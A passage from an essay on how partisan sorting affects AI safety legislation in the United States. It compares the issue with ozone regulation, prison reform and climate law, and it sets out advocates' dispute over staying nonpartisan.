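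In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, appeared with Nancy Pelosi in an advertisement calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, he called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years, rejecting his association with Pelosi as much as the policy.

Agreement on ozone was easier to reach. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later Ronald Reagan's government helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which committed rich countries to halving their use of the chemicals responsible. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Some of Reagan's officials had objected, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. But DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, had accepted the need for international limits in 1986 and was working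 on substitutes. Some Europeans suspected that it wanted a treaty so that it could sell those substitutes. David Sacks makes a similar accusation against Anthropic, but DuPont's motives did not make the treaty less effective at protecting the ozone layer.

The Montreal Protocol shows that a conservative government will regulate an industry when the danger is clear and the remedy is cheap. It doesn't show that parties can agree on an issue after sorting on it, because they had not sorted much on ozone beforehand. AI has few leading developers, just as ozone-depleting chemicals had few producers, but nobody can sell a harmless substitute for a frontier model.

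Prison reform is a better test because it began with a damaging label, "soft on crime". In the 1988 campaign, Republicans attacked Michael Dukakis over Willie Horton, a murderer who had committed more violent crimes while on weekend release from a Massachusetts prison. For years afterwards, politicians in both parties feared that label. In 2007 a Republican and a Democrat in the Texas legislature persuaded their colleagues to pay for treatment and supervision instead of building more prisons. A conservative think tank in Austin turned this into a national campaign called Right on Crime, with support from Reagan's attorney general, Edwin Meese, and the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist. Its supporters presented prisons as an expensive government programme with poor results.

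Gingrich joined them. He had regretted sitting beside Pelosi, but he was comfortable appearing with Meese and Norquist, and no conservative could easily call that group soft on crime. In 2018 the Senate voted 87 to 12 for the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences, and Trump signed it. Ted Cruz voted for it after its sponsors agreed to exclude more violent offenders.

The messengers may deserve only part of the credit for prison reform. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, so voters were less frightened, and the reforms were expected to save money. A conservative who asks for a pause in AI development has to defend an enormous cost, while one who asks for published safety plans is in a position more like the prison reformers'.

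### When sorting helps

Sorting can also help pass laws. A party that adopts an issue will give it committee time and keep it on the agenda, and a party with a majority may not need the other party's votes. Colorado's Democrats passed their insurance law without Republicans. In 2022, Democrats in Congress passed the country's largest climate law, with roughly $370 billion of spending and tax credits for clean energy, without any Republican votes. If they had waited for Republican support, they would probably have passed nothing on that scale.

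The disadvantage appeared three years later, when Republicans ended or shortened many of the tax credits in the same 2025 package from which the Senate had removed the freeze on state AI laws. Biden's executive order on AI lasted an even shorter time, less than 15 months.

How much partisan sorting matters depends partly on where a law is passed. Democrats are unlikely to lose control of California soon, and most leading American AI developers do business there, so a state law that only Democrats support could bind the industry for years unless Congress overrides it. In Washington, where control changes often and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, a party acting alone achieves less, and what it achieves doesn't last as long.

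How much it matters that a law lasts also depends on when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030 might reasonably prefer a strong law that lasts three years to a weak one that lasts thirty. But people who expect AI to be dangerous for decades should care more about what the other party will do when it returns to power.

### The advocates' dispute

People who work on AI safety disagree about how to respond to this sorting. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, accepts that advocates must engage in politics to win treaties and licensing rules, but argues that they should keep quiet about housing, immigration and the Middle East. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns on television that an asteroid may hit Earth but also posts constantly about zoning reform, which would make people start to wonder how serious the threat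 was. The essay also says that safety organizations should be formally nonpartisan and cultivate allies in both parties.

In terms of the worked example, an advocate's other opinions lower *t* for everyone who disagrees with those opinions. The essay blames what happened to climate policy partly on undisciplined activists, and also on fossil fuel companies and remedies that already appealed to the left. The last two seem more important, because an activist who never mentioned any other subject would still have been asking for a carbon tax.

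One commenter replied that the safety community should have joined the left. In his view, people who were "allergic to the left" went to work for AI companies and helped them race, and a left-wing suspicion of profit would have kept them out. The essay's defender answered that much of the left regards AI as a scam, so an alliance would tie the safety community to people who reject its main premise. The defender added that Republicans were in power. The midterms have since weakened that point, but Trump can still veto a bill. Bernie Sanders is the obvious counterexample on the left, as Josh Hawley is on the right.

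Advocates also disagree about whether it was wise to support Biden's executive order. Some think it was careless to support a measure that no Republican had endorsed, especially one that would have reduced the risk only slightly. Others answer that Congress seemed unlikely to act and that the order made safety testing a normal subject for government.

Prison reform suggests that the essay's advice to avoid other causes suits some advocates better than others. A research group that wants both parties to believe its reports has good reason to follow it. But Meese and Norquist persuaded conservatives because their views on crime and taxes were well known, and they would not have had that reputation if they had avoided every other subject. Geoffrey Miller was attempting something similar when he denounced AI developers at the National Conservatism conference, though the more he made fear of AI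 a conservative cause, the harder he made it for Democrats to join him.
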